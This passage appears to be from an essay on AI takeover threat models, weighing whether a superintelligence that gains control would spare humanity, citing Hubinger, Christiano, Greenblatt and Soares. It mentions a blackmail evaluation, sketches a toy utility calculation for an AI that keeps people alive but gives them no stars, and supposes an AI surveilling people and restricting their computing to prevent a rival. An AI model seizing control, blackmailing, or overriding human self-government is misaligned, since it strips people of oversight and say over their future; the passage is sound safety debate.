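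Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, is positive about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical human would want. But he remains very worried about future systems.

This evidence favors Christiano's view that training can produce something like concern. If sparing people took only a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI could care much less than these models seem to and still do it. But its concern would have to last through far more training, great changes in ability and the discovery that people could no longer stop it. No current test can reproduce those conditions. A model's refusal to blackmail Kyle while working as an office assistant is only weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled every power station.

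### Surviving without being in charge

A billionth of the Sun's output is about 19,000 times as much energy as people use now. If an AI gave people that much and let them use it as they liked, they could all be rich. But an AI with only slight concern might give them just enough to stay alive, perhaps in a shelter on a planet where nothing else lived.

The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% gives an example of how an AI could value people's lives and still leave them almost nothing. Suppose it counts each human death as a loss of 1, each star it uses itself as a gain of 1,000 and each star people use as a gain of 10. This AI would count killing all 8 billion people as being as bad as losing 8 million stars, so it would delay its expansion to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star it could use, because each one would be a net loss of 990.

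Greenblatt therefore expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if everyone survives. People would have no say over almost everything that happened afterwards, including whether distant stars held happy beings, suffering ones or nobody. Someone who cares mostly about friends and family might accept that if the alternative was death. For someone who cares most about what humanity could become, survival would recover only a tiny part of what people had lost.

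Feeding people would take few of an AI's resources, but letting them govern themselves might put it at risk, because a free society could build the rival superintelligence that Soares describes. To prevent that, the AI would probably have to watch people closely and restrict what they did with computers for as long as they lived. An AI that cared enough about people to spend a billionth of its resources on them might provide food, medicine and sunlight but not accept the risk of a rival.
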